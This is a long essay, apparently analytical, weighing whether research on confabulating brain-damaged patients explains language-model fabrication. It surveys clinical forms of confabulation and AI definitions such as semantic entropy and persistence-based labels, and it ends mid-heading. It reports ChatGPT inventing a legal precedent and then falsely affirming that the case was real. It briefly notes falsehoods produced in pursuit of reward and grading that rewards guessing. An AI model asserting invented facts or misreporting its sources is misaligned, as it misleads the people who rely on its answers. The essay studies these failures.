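# What clinical confabulation research can and cannot tell us about language model fabrication

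## Confabulating patients and fabricating language models

Clinical confabulation is a symptom of some brain disorders in which a patient gives a false memory report, or makes some other false statement, without intending to deceive. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described it in the 1880s in people with severe memory loss, many of them heavy drinkers, and neurologists and psychologists have argued about its causes ever since. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce fluent false statements. The common name for this is hallucination, but many writers now call it confabulation, which suggests that research on patients might explain why models do it, or even how to fix it. Fabrication is a more neutral term for invented content that a language model presents as fact, and it leaves open whether the research on patients applies.

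### A patient and a chatbot

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man, C, whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement in the early 2000s. C drank a bottle of whisky a day and had Korsakoff syndrome, a lasting memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). He gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. He thought Margaret Thatcher was Prime Minister and Richard Nixon was President, although they never held office at the same time. After about ten weeks in hospital, he told his doctors that he had been there two days. He said he had not seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother was visiting every week. C also said that he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster and had worked as an aircraft technician the year before. Both statements had once been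 true, but he had held that job some thirty years earlier.

In 2023 a lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents that would help his client, Roberto Mata, in a New York suit against the airline Avianca. ChatGPT supplied cases with dates and citations. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 federal appeals decision, but no such decision exists. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel, whose opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* describes the episode, fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

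People use the word "confabulation" for both patients and language models because both give specific, fluent, wrong answers and invent more when challenged. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for 30 years. When asked how he could then have four children, he said they were adopted.

But much of what C said had once been true of his own life and was recalled in the wrong context, whereas *Varghese* was never a real case.

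### The forms of clinical confabulation

Memory researchers separate episodic memory, which holds events a person has lived through, from semantic memory, which holds general facts. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation*, a review for clinicians, gives the examples of having eaten fish for dinner today (episodic) and rectangles having four sides (semantic). Memory for facts about one's own life, such as one's address or number of children, is called personal semantic memory.

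Clinical confabulation mostly concerns episodic memory. Kopelman gave C the Confabulation Battery, a set of questions by the neuropsychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba that covers each kind of memory and includes some questions whose right answer is "I don't know". C produced 11 confabulations about episodes, 9 about where and when he was, 7 about personal facts and only 2 about general knowledge. Two healthy people of his age averaged 5 confabulations on the general knowledge questions, so C was no more prone than they were to wrong answers about the world at large. This is a problem for the comparison with language models, because a model has no lived events to misremember, and the fabrications that cause trouble in courtrooms are about the world at large.

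In 1987, Kopelman also drew the distinction that most clinicians still use, between provoked confabulation, which occurs in response to a question or memory test, and spontaneous confabulation, which the patient offers without prompting. Earlier writers had mixed up what triggers a confabulation with what it contains. In 1901, Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished "confabulation of embarrassment", which supposedly covers a gap in memory, from a spontaneous kind that was often fantastic, and Nelson Berlyne kept much the same split in 1972. Kopelman's terms describe only the trigger. Psychiatric Times reports that he also noticed that provoked confabulations resemble the mistakes healthy people make when recalling something after a long delay. On that view, provoked confabulation is ordinary reconstruction from a weak memory trace, and spontaneous confabulation is the real pathology. Others replied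 that spontaneous confabulation is a more severe form of the same thing.

Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tested that reply on 16 patients with severe amnesia. They measured provoked confabulation by counting intrusions, the false words a patient adds when recalling a list. They classed patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had ever acted on a confabulation, a stricter condition that later work calls behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. If spontaneous confabulation were a more severe form of provoked confabulation, the six patients who met this condition should have produced more intrusions than the other ten, but they did not. One of the six, a 58-year-old woman who made no intrusions, packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy had not been fed, though all her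 children were adults. A 42-year-old woman made 37 intrusions, where healthy people make about one, yet never confabulated in conversation. Because each problem can occur without the other, a pattern neurologists call a double dissociation, it is hard to treat one as a milder version of the other.

The suitcase is also evidence about intent. Someone who packs to leave, and gets upset when told that her children have grown up, is not pretending, though staff often take confabulating patients for liars.

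Schnider later replaced the two-way split with four forms, which Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, examined in 29 amnesic patients.

| Form | What the patient does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions in memory tests | Recalls items that were not on the list | The woman with 37 false words |
| Momentary confabulation | Gives a false account in reply to a question or remark | C explaining that his brother had emigrated |
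| Fantastic confabulation | Tells nonsensical or impossible stories | A man of 34 who said that soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy |
| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | Acts on the false account, and is disoriented | A patient who kept preparing for dinner guests while in hospital |

The forms of confabulation overlap. Behaviourally spontaneous confabulators also give false accounts in conversation, so Nahum and colleagues treat their condition as a special case of the momentary form, and some momentary confabulations occur without a question to prompt them. Still, patients who showed a lot of one form could show little or none of another. The man with the helicopter story gave 21 false answers to Dalla Barba's questions, more than anyone else, but made only one intrusion. Another patient made 20 intrusions but never acted on a false memory.

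The forms of confabulation were also associated with different weaknesses. Nothing that Nahum and colleagues measured predicted intrusions. Patients produced more momentary confabulations the more they slowed down when a pencil-and-paper task required them to alternate between two sequences. This slowing accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in scores on Dalla Barba's questions. Patients who acted on their confabulations had particular difficulty with two tasks that test whether a person notices that a memory or an expectation no longer applies. The samples were small, with ten patients in the behaviourally spontaneous group and only one fantastic confabulator, and the laboratory that proposed the list of forms also supplied most of the evidence for it. The distinction between intrusions and acted-on confabulations has the strongest support, because it was found in 1996 and again in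 2012.

### Causes, and why amnesia is not enough

The classic cause of confabulation is Korsakoff syndrome. Another is the rupture of an aneurysm (a weak, ballooning spot) on the anterior communicating artery. This short vessel joins the arteries on the two sides of the front of the brain and supplies the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the region above the eye sockets near the midline. Head injury, encephalitis and dementia can also cause confabulation. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* notes that it is rarer in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, argues that where the damage is matters much more than what kind it is. Leaving aside dementia and acute confusion, every patient on record with a well-defined lesion who acted on confabulations had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex or to something directly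 connected with it.

The evidence indicates that severe amnesia alone does not explain confabulation. Psychiatric Times cites work in which the severity of amnesia did not correspond to the tendency to confabulate, and reports of patients who confabulated with no memory deficit. Confabulation can also stop while amnesia persists. Kopelman describes a 47-year-old secretary, F, who confabulated profusely when she was admitted to hospital but had stopped within about a month. About two months later, her IQ was 115, the same as her doctors' estimate of its level before the illness, but she still scored below 50 on a memory scale with an average of 100. Schnider and colleagues gave their amnesic patients long recognition tests and found that several, including some who acted on their confabulations, could store new pictures or words about as well as healthy people, yet still got their situation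 wrong.

Damage to the hippocampus, the structure that people most need for forming new memories of events, does not cause confabulation by itself, but it does not prevent it either. In *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) know of no equivalent of confabulation in patients whose hippocampi alone are damaged. Such patients get individual facts wrong, but their stories are coherent. Kopelman's patient D, who had damage to both temporal lobes (where the hippocampi lie) and none to the frontal lobes, gave only one confabulation on the entire battery. Schnider objects to the stronger claim that extensive hippocampal damage protects against confabulation, since some confabulators have very extensive damage there. Both positions are consistent with the case of one woman in the series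 of Nahum and colleagues. She had lost tissue in both medial temporal lobes to encephalitis and acted on her confabulations, but the disease had also reached her posterior orbitofrontal cortex.

Brain-network studies support the same conclusion. *A human memory circuit derived from brain lesions causing amnesia* examined 53 lesions that had caused amnesia and found that more than 95 per cent of the locations were functionally connected to a single spot in the hippocampus. *Network Localization of Spontaneous Confabulation* did the same with 25 lesions that had caused spontaneous confabulation. All 25 were connected to the mammillary bodies, two small structures at the base of the brain, and they had stronger connections to the orbitofrontal cortex than the amnesia lesions had. The connections come from a database of 1,000 scans and not from the patients themselves, so they show where the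 problem tends to lie but give little evidence about what those regions do.

Confabulation requires some fault besides a failure of memory storage, usually towards the front of the brain. Frontal damage alone doesn't fully explain it, however. The spontaneous confabulators in the 1996 study did no worse than the other amnesic patients on standard tests of frontal function. Kopelman's patient E had large areas of dead tissue in both medial frontal lobes and was classed as non-confabulating, although E gave 7 false answers about personal facts and another 7 to questions that called for "I don't know". The main dispute in the field is over what the additional fault is. Candidates include a wish to fill gaps, a lost sense of what is current, a faulty check on retrieved memories and confusion over where a memory came from.

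### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

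P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The numbers inside the function, called its weights, start out random, and there are billions of them or more. In pretraining, engineers run the model over a huge body of text and score each prediction by its loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An automatic procedure then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Because predicting "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is" gives a lower loss than spreading the probability over a hundred cities, the weights come to hold a good deal of factual information, which is called parametric knowledge.

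That score does not measure whether the text is true. After the words "Varghese v." in a legal brief, the likely continuation is a company's name, then a volume number, a court and a year. A model can learn this format from real citations and then use it to cite a case that doesn't exist.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with three more questions. Developers therefore train it further as an assistant. They have it imitate good sample conversations, then let it produce many answers, grade them, and adjust the weights to make highly graded answers more likely. Abstention, in which the model declines to answer or outputs that it does not know, depends heavily on this stage. The finished assistant can also draw on its context window, which is the text available to it as it produces each token, including the user's question, any documents or search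 results, and its own answer so far. Many current assistants search the web and write out long reasoning before they reply, but they still generate text one token at a time.

The model processes text in layers, often dozens of them. Each token enters as a list of several thousand numbers. In every layer, one component (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, another transforms each token's list separately, and the model adds both results to the existing list. The model uses the final list to compute the probabilities for the next token. The intermediate lists make up the model's internal activity. Researchers can record every number in them, but they cannot record a brain's activity this completely.

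A model's internal activity is harder to interpret than to record. Some patterns of activity, which researchers call features, respond to a recognisable concept, such as a city or a programming error. To find out whether the activity carries particular information, researchers can also train a simple classifier called a probe. They record the activity, a list of numbers, for each of, say, a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones. They then fit a weight to each position in the list so that the weighted sum separates the two sets. If the probe works on new statements, the information is present in the activity, but the model may not use it, since a probe detects only a correlation.

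To establish cause and effect, researchers need to change a system's internal activity deliberately and observe the output. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in a language model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the bridge. A brain lesion is also an intervention, but an undesigned one. It damages several regions and happens once, to one person, and there is seldom a good record of the person's memory beforehand. In a model, researchers can switch one feature off, run ten thousand questions, switch it back on and run them again. Claims about mechanism are therefore much easier to check in models than in patients, and comparisons between the two should take advantage of that.

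### Three tests for a clinical account

A clinical account of confabulation can be relevant to language models in more than one way, so it helps to ask three separate questions about each account.

Fluent, false output is too little evidence that confabulating patients and language models behave alike. A serious comparison also covers which questions trigger the errors, what kind of content the errors contain, what happens when they are challenged, and which abilities stay intact. C and ChatGPT are both fluent, but their errors differ in content. The patient who gets up one morning and packs also has hardly any counterpart in a chatbot, which produces text only when a user writes to it.

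One test of whether a clinical account applies to a language model is whether a part with the same function fails. Clinical accounts usually name a function that the damaged brain has lost, such as rejecting memories that have nothing to do with the present. To pass this test, an account needs a component or pattern of activity in the model that performs this function, and evidence that fabrications follow when it fails. A probe can suggest a candidate, but an intervention provides stronger evidence if disabling the candidate produces more fabrications, restoring it produces fewer, and the model's other abilities remain steady throughout.

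Similar behaviour in patients and language models does not show that the same part has failed. The woman with the suitcase and the woman with the 37 false words both sincerely reported false memories after brain damage. By a loose behavioural standard they had the same disorder, yet each lacked the other's symptom. If different failures can produce similar errors in two human brains, they can certainly do so in a brain and a piece of software. The content of a false report is also a poor guide to its cause. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who told a radiologist that he had only come to accompany a friend to the neurology department, where the friend's neurologist noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing because the story sounded like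 a normal memory. Language models, moreover, are trained largely to imitate human text, which is full of people misremembering things and defending what they said. A model can learn to sound like a person making these errors whatever is going on inside it, so similar wording is very weak evidence of a similar cause.

One test of a clinical account of language model fabrication is whether it predicts an experimental result that was not already known. It is easy to describe a familiar fabrication in clinical terms, and with half a dozen theories to choose from, one will always seem to fit. A prediction can turn out to be wrong. For example, an account might predict that a certain change to the prompt will reduce one type of fabrication but not another, or that a check on retrieved information occurs at a particular stage of processing and that disabling it will leave recall intact. An account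 could pass this test even if it were wrong about the mechanism, provided it led researchers to an experiment they would not otherwise have run. The prediction should also be one that machine-learning researchers would not have guessed from their own work, because otherwise the research on patients has added nothing.

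## What AI researchers mean by confabulation

AI researchers have not agreed on what counts as confabulation, which leaves a clinical account of fabrication without a clear phenomenon to explain. Some use the word for any fluent mistake. Others reserve it for a class of errors so narrow that identifying a single case takes a batch of test prompts. The two most carefully worked-out definitions share an author, but a clear case of confabulation under one can fall outside the other.

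### A replacement for "hallucination"

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside cause, such as a voice in an empty room. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) pointed out that language models have no sensory experiences. They proposed "confabulation" instead, meaning producing incorrect details without recognising that they are incorrect. Their objection to "hallucination" is fair, and other medical writers have since repeated it.

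Smith and colleagues then compared language models to the left hemisphere of the brain. In their account, the right hemisphere supplies context and judgement. When it is damaged, the left hemisphere takes over, and the patient becomes literal-minded, absorbed in detail and unrealistically optimistic about himself. They suggest that a chatbot resembles this unchecked left hemisphere, and that a doctor who reviews its output supplies the missing context and judgement.

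The anatomy does not support the comparison. Smith and colleagues first link confabulation to a general unawareness of one's own deficits, which is common after right-sided strokes. A few paragraphs later, they write as though they had linked confabulation itself to right-sided damage. But the classic causes of confabulation damage areas close to the brain's midline, and the damage Schnider found in patients who act on their confabulations is not consistently on either side. Smith and colleagues take their account of the two hemispheres from a single source, a chapter in Iain McGilchrist's *The Matter with Things*.

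The hemisphere comparison is no stronger on the model's side. A language model's layers are not divided into left and right, and Smith and colleagues do not say which component corresponds to either hemisphere. Their advice that people should check the output was not new. They also expected developers to combine several specialised models, as the brain combines its regions. Developers have since done so, but an engineer can think of having one program check another without reading about hemispheres. Three years later, *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cited Smith and colleagues for a link between confabulation and weak monitoring by the right hemisphere, although Smith and colleagues' article is an opinion piece with nine references and no data.

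### One word for many kinds of error

Other researchers use the word for nearly all mistakes or for one particular kind. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, use it for all fluent but incorrect content. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, restricts it to invented content that is foreign to the subject, and classes an incorrect claim within the right conceptual frame as a factual error. Zhou and colleagues would call the wrong year for a real treaty a confabulation, but Marín probably would not. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, have the narrowest subject matter, since they study only invented facts about entities unknown to the model.

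*TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about videos, defines a confabulation as any confident answer to a question that the video leaves unanswerable. In 87 to 99 per cent of these failures, depending on the model, the answer described things that were not in the video. This use of the term is close to something a clinician would look for, since Dalla Barba's battery for patients also includes questions whose right answer is "I don't know".

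*Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) uses the term in the other sense, for models that invent a past for themselves, such as having volunteered on a youth crisis line. When a user described a personal experience and asked for one in return, one reasoning model made up autobiographical details in about 40 per cent of its turns. The content resembles what patients say about their own lives, but an instruction can remove the behaviour. A conversational habit learned from human text seems a better explanation than anything like a memory fault.

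A few researchers see merit in confabulation. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, define it as an impulse to turn scanty information into a coherent story, and argue that people do the same to make sense of the world. They scored replies in three collections of dialogues, from 0 to 1, for how much they read like stories. False replies scored higher on average in all three, but the evidence about models is thin. The averages were 0.620 against 0.518 in a collection of replies written by people, but only 0.655 against 0.638 in the one where ChatGPT had written the false replies. *Critical Confabulation* proposes using models to fill gaps that social inequality has left in historical archives, within the limits of the evidence. A conjecture that a historian has asked for is not like clinical confabulation.

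### Answers that change from one sample to the next

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices among likely tokens. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, even though its instructions are identical. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors learned from bad data, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think these have different causes, even if the output looks the same.

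To find arbitrary answers, Farquhar and colleagues put the same question to the model ten times and sort the answers by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together, so another language model checks whether each answer implies the other, and two answers share a cluster if both implications hold. The spread across clusters is the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

In the simpler version of the method, p(c) is the share of answers that fall in cluster c. The main version weights answers by the probability the model gave them, but counting answers works about as well and requires no access to the model's internals.

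Suppose a lawyer asks which US federal appeals court decided an obscure case. Of ten answers, four name the Second Circuit, three the Eleventh, two the Ninth and one the Fifth. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so:

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten different answers would give the maximum entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten answers named the Second Circuit, they would form one cluster with a share of 1, and the entropy would be 0 because ln 1 = 0, whether or not the Second Circuit was right.

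Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of model and task. Their main score was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. This is good evidence that shifting answers are a warning sign. The scores don't directly measure how well the method finds confabulations, because answers were marked only right or wrong, and the wrong ones included errors the model makes consistently, which the definition excludes.

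The clustering can also be wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different clusters and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) use the same definition of confabulation and add that the clusters can depend on the order in which the software compares the answers.

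### Answers that no rewording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, start from nearly the opposite property. Yarin Gal of Oxford also co-wrote the semantic entropy paper, but here an error is a confabulation only if it survives every attempt to draw out the right answer. The researchers put each question to a model in its original form, c₀, and then under a set of variations: 30 paraphrases, three or four different instructions, and five settings for how the software picks tokens. None of the variations adds a hint. Each question then gets one label:

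- Not a hallucination (NH): the answer to c₀ is correct.
- Semantic illusion (SI): the answer to c₀ is wrong, but the answer under at least one variation is correct.
- Expressed uncertainty (UNK): no answer is correct, and at least one expresses uncertainty.
- Confabulation (CF): no answer is correct, and none expresses uncertainty.

In symbols, a question is CF if correct(c) = 0 and uncertain(c) = 0 for every condition c. It is SI if correct(c₀) = 0 but correct(c) = 1 for some other c. Only SI and CF count as hallucinations. The name "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. De Boer and colleagues use the same question to illustrate confabulation.

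The lawyer's question shows where the two definitions part. The table assumes that the model's answer to the original prompt was wrong.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 4, 3, 2, 1, and the single answer is right | 1.28 | The nine wrong answers are confabulations | Semantic illusion |
| Split 4, 3, 2, 1, and all are wrong | 1.28 | All ten are confabulations | Confabulation, if no variation produces a right answer or an admission of uncertainty |
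| Ten identical wrong answers | 0 | Not a confabulation | Confabulation, on the same condition |

The sotorasib question belongs in the first row. It is the main example of a confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues, but a semantic illusion for Kim and colleagues because the model sometimes answers it correctly. Yet both groups attribute what they call confabulations to knowledge that the model lacks or, in Kim's version, cannot access. Missing knowledge might well produce both patterns, but if it does, neither pattern is a reliable sign of it.

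Kim's labels can also misrepresent what a model knows. There are 13 federal appeals courts. A model that guessed one at random for each of 30 paraphrases would name the right one at least once about 91 per cent of the time. The lawyer's question would then count as a semantic illusion, implying that the model had accessible knowledge of the answer. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases do not give the answer away, but that does not rule out lucky guesses. For the median semantic illusion, only 17 per cent of paraphrases drew a right answer from one model and 13 per cent from the other. Conversely, a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it for every paraphrase, and its error would then be labelled a confabulation even though it is not filling a gap in its knowledge. De Boer and colleagues call such a model misinformed and do not count its error as a confabulation.

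Still, Kim and colleagues had good reason to want more precise labels. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 per cent defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, while 40 per cent defined it as any factual error, 21 per cent as output unfaithful to a source, and 4 per cent as output that contradicts itself. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

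The researchers then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They labelled the errors twice, once with instructions that only asked for an answer, and once with an added instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". They used the added instruction only for labelling, not when running the methods. The seven methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty had the following averages under each set of labels.

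| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed (labels made without the invitation) | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed (labels made with the invitation) | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected once detected (labels made without the invitation) | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected once detected (labels made with the invitation) | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The methods differed so widely in how much they missed (standard deviations were above 20 points) that the first row shows no real difference between confabulations and semantic illusions. The difference in correction is much clearer. Methods that use outside knowledge did better, but even they corrected only about 20 per cent of the confabulations they detected. Among the signs of uncertainty, those in the model's internal activity were best at exposing confabulations and those in the answer's wording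 were worst. The poor result for wording is expected, because a confabulation by definition contains no words of doubt.

A sceptic could say the same of the correction results, because an error that no rewording fixes is bound to be hard to fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original prompt, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the label still applies only to questions the model never got right. The figure for outside knowledge is more informative, because the definition doesn't imply that supplying facts should fail four times out of five.

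Inviting the models to decline when unsure changed how their errors were labelled. Confabulations fell from 36 to 4 per cent of errors, while expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 per cent. A single "I don't know" among all the variations of a question is enough to move it from one class to the other, so the change does not mean the models reliably expressed uncertainty. But most of these confabulations came from models that had not been told they could decline.

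### Kopelman's categories on a small model

*The Character of Confabulation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns Kopelman's clinical distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation into three measurements: how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, as a stand-in for confident delivery; how much elaboration surrounds the answer; and the gap between the model's stated and actual confidence, as a stand-in for failed self-monitoring. The data were 200 responses to trivia questions, generated by one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers.

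With reasoning switched off, the model refused to answer 69 per cent of the time. With reasoning switched on, it attempted every question and confabulated on 66 per cent of them. The study classed these confabulations as spontaneous (29 per cent of all questions) or provoked (37 per cent). Accuracy rose from 3 to 17 per cent. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would have shown this improvement but not the change from refusing to fabricating.

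However, the clinical terms fit badly. Kopelman distinguished confabulations by what triggers them, and every answer here was a reply to a trivia question, so all of them were provoked. Calling the confident, elaborate ones "spontaneous" repeats the confusion between trigger and content that Kopelman set out to clear up.

The swing from refusal to fabrication is too large to be chance. If the 200 generations were divided evenly between the two conditions, the margin of error on the 66 per cent is about nine points. But the finding comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind the main chatbots. Its developers trained it to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, so switching the reasoning off may put it in a format that was rare in its training. *TRAPSBench* found the opposite effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which abstained on unanswerable questions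 more often with reasoning on, by 4 to 13 percentage points. Cutting back another model's reasoning made little difference. In 24 per cent of a Qwen model's confabulations, the reasoning expressed doubt that the final answer left out. The effect evidently depends on how developers trained the reasoning, and one small model cannot show the usual direction of the effect.

### Belief and bullshit

Clinical writers sometimes call confabulation "honest lying". *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) follows the philosopher William Hirstein in holding that confabulating patients believe their explanations, and de Boer and colleagues say that they typically do. Most AI researchers leave belief out when they borrow the word. An exception is *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024), which tested prompts that refer a model to a nonexistent section and suggests that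 models may "honestly believe" in that section.

There is much better evidence of belief in patients, such as the woman with the packed suitcase, than in models. A model that answers a prompt about a missing section as if the section existed has only produced text that fits the prompt, as its training would lead us to expect. If its answers to one question split 4, 3, 2 and 1 among four courts, it can hardly believe any of them. Li and Du similarly take inconsistent answers as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief. If a model repeats the same error however the question is reworded, it at least behaves as if it had a fixed opinion.

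Some philosophers would rather call the output bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. They argue that a chatbot either has no intentions, and so no intention to tell the truth, or has intentions that come from a design aimed at humanlike text, which need not be true. Either way, they conclude, the output is at least "soft" bullshit, which is produced without concern for truth but also without any attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They also object that "hallucination" implies an abnormal process, whereas a chatbot produces true and false sentences in the same way.

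That last objection is serious, and it applies to "confabulation" as well. C had an ordinary memory before he fell ill, and the damage to his brain explains the change, but ChatGPT invented *Varghese* without any such damage.

The argument from intentions is weaker. A rock does not intend to tell the truth either, as the philosophers admit, so the first half shows little about chatbots in particular. The second half leaves out the later stage of training, in which developers grade answers partly for accuracy. Right and wrong answers also differ measurably, which they would not if models were wholly insensitive to truth. Semantic entropy distinguishes them well above chance, and signals in a model's internal activity help detect confabulations that the wording does not reveal. A model may contain this information without using it, so these differences do not amount to concern for truth in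 the human sense, but "indifferent" is too strong.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" as metaphors for those mistakes. A metaphor should explain one thing through another that people understand better. In their account, it fails if the two things are not similar enough, if nobody can say what corresponds to what, or if the second thing is itself unclear. The last problem may apply to confabulation, because clinicians still dispute its causes. Pantsar and Fabry ask what anyone would lose by giving up mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes.

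*Borrowing Carefully* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *NEJM AI*, defends "confabulation" as a more fitting term to borrow than "hallucination", and distinguishes an ordinary form from a delusional one. But being better than "hallucination" is a weak reason to choose "confabulation", because "fabrication" is also better and doesn't suggest a diagnosis. About 40 per cent of researchers preferred "fabrication" in an earlier survey that Kim and colleagues cite.

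### What a clinician would recognise

A clinician would recognize parts of the condition in several of these definitions, but none describes all of it. The clinical definition does not depend on whether a patient would say the same thing again.

Arbitrariness is the least familiar part. Researchers can reset a model to exactly the same state before each of ten samples, but a patient who hears a question ten times may remember it, tire of it or get annoyed. Some of the clearest clinical cases are also not at all arbitrary. The patient who kept preparing for dinner guests would presumably have given much the same answer each time to any question about the evening's plans, so the semantic entropy of those answers would have been close to zero.

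Kim's combination of persistence and confidence is closer to that patient's conviction, and a doctor could test for it roughly by asking the same question in several ways. But the label would also fit a healthy person who learned a wrong date at school, and a patient who confabulates all day would lose it by saying "I'm not sure" once. Answering unanswerable questions corresponds to an item on the clinical battery, yet Kopelman classed patient E as non-confabulating after E gave seven false answers to such questions. The broad definition used by Zhou and colleagues, fluent and incorrect, describes C well enough, but it also describes anyone who confidently gives a wrong answer.

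De Boer and colleagues see patients and models as alike mainly in their observable behaviour and call the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different. They still think clinical ideas can help engineers. A hypothesis about patients can suggest an experiment on models even if the two fields never agree on a definition, but researchers need to state which kind of error they are studying. In Kim's tests, the same methods corrected nearly 30 per cent of one kind of error and under 4 per cent of another, and readers cannot tell from the word "confabulation" alone which kind a researcher has studied.

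## Whether missing knowledge explains invented answers

Writers who call fabrication "confabulation" often have an explanation in mind as well as a name. It goes roughly like this:

1. Confabulating patients have gaps in their memories, and they invent things to fill them.
2. Language models invent things where they lack knowledge.
3. So patients and models make things up for the same reason.

The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true, because a gap in knowledge alone doesn't make anyone invent an answer. Healthy people have memory gaps too, but if asked what they did on 13 March 1985, most will say they don't know. The explanation has to cover why a patient or a model answers anyway. The traditional explanation for patients is embarrassment, and the best-developed one for models is that developers grade them in a way that rewards guessing.

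### The embarrassed patient

Van der Horst took up Bonhoeffer's idea of a "confabulation of embarrassment" in 1932. Schnider and colleagues note that the name implies that the patient senses the memory failure, although Van der Horst did not settle whether the patient covers it up consciously. In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-IV, described confabulation in general as reciting imaginary events "to fill gaps in memory". The idea still survives in philosophy, where *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who said that his four children were adopted, as filling gaps in his knowledge of his past with plausible hypotheses.

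Embarrassment is a poor explanation for confabulation in patients who don't realise that anything is wrong. The woman who packed her suitcase to look after her little boy was unaware of her memory problems. When examiners asked her to recall a word list, she was usually astonished to hear that she had learned one. Schnider (2003) adds that some confabulators have no gap in memory to fill, which fits the normal recognition scores of some patients in the 1996 study.

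A patient who feels no shame might still fill gaps out of a habit of answering. To test this, researchers asked patients questions that they could not answer from memory.

### Who is Princess Lolita?

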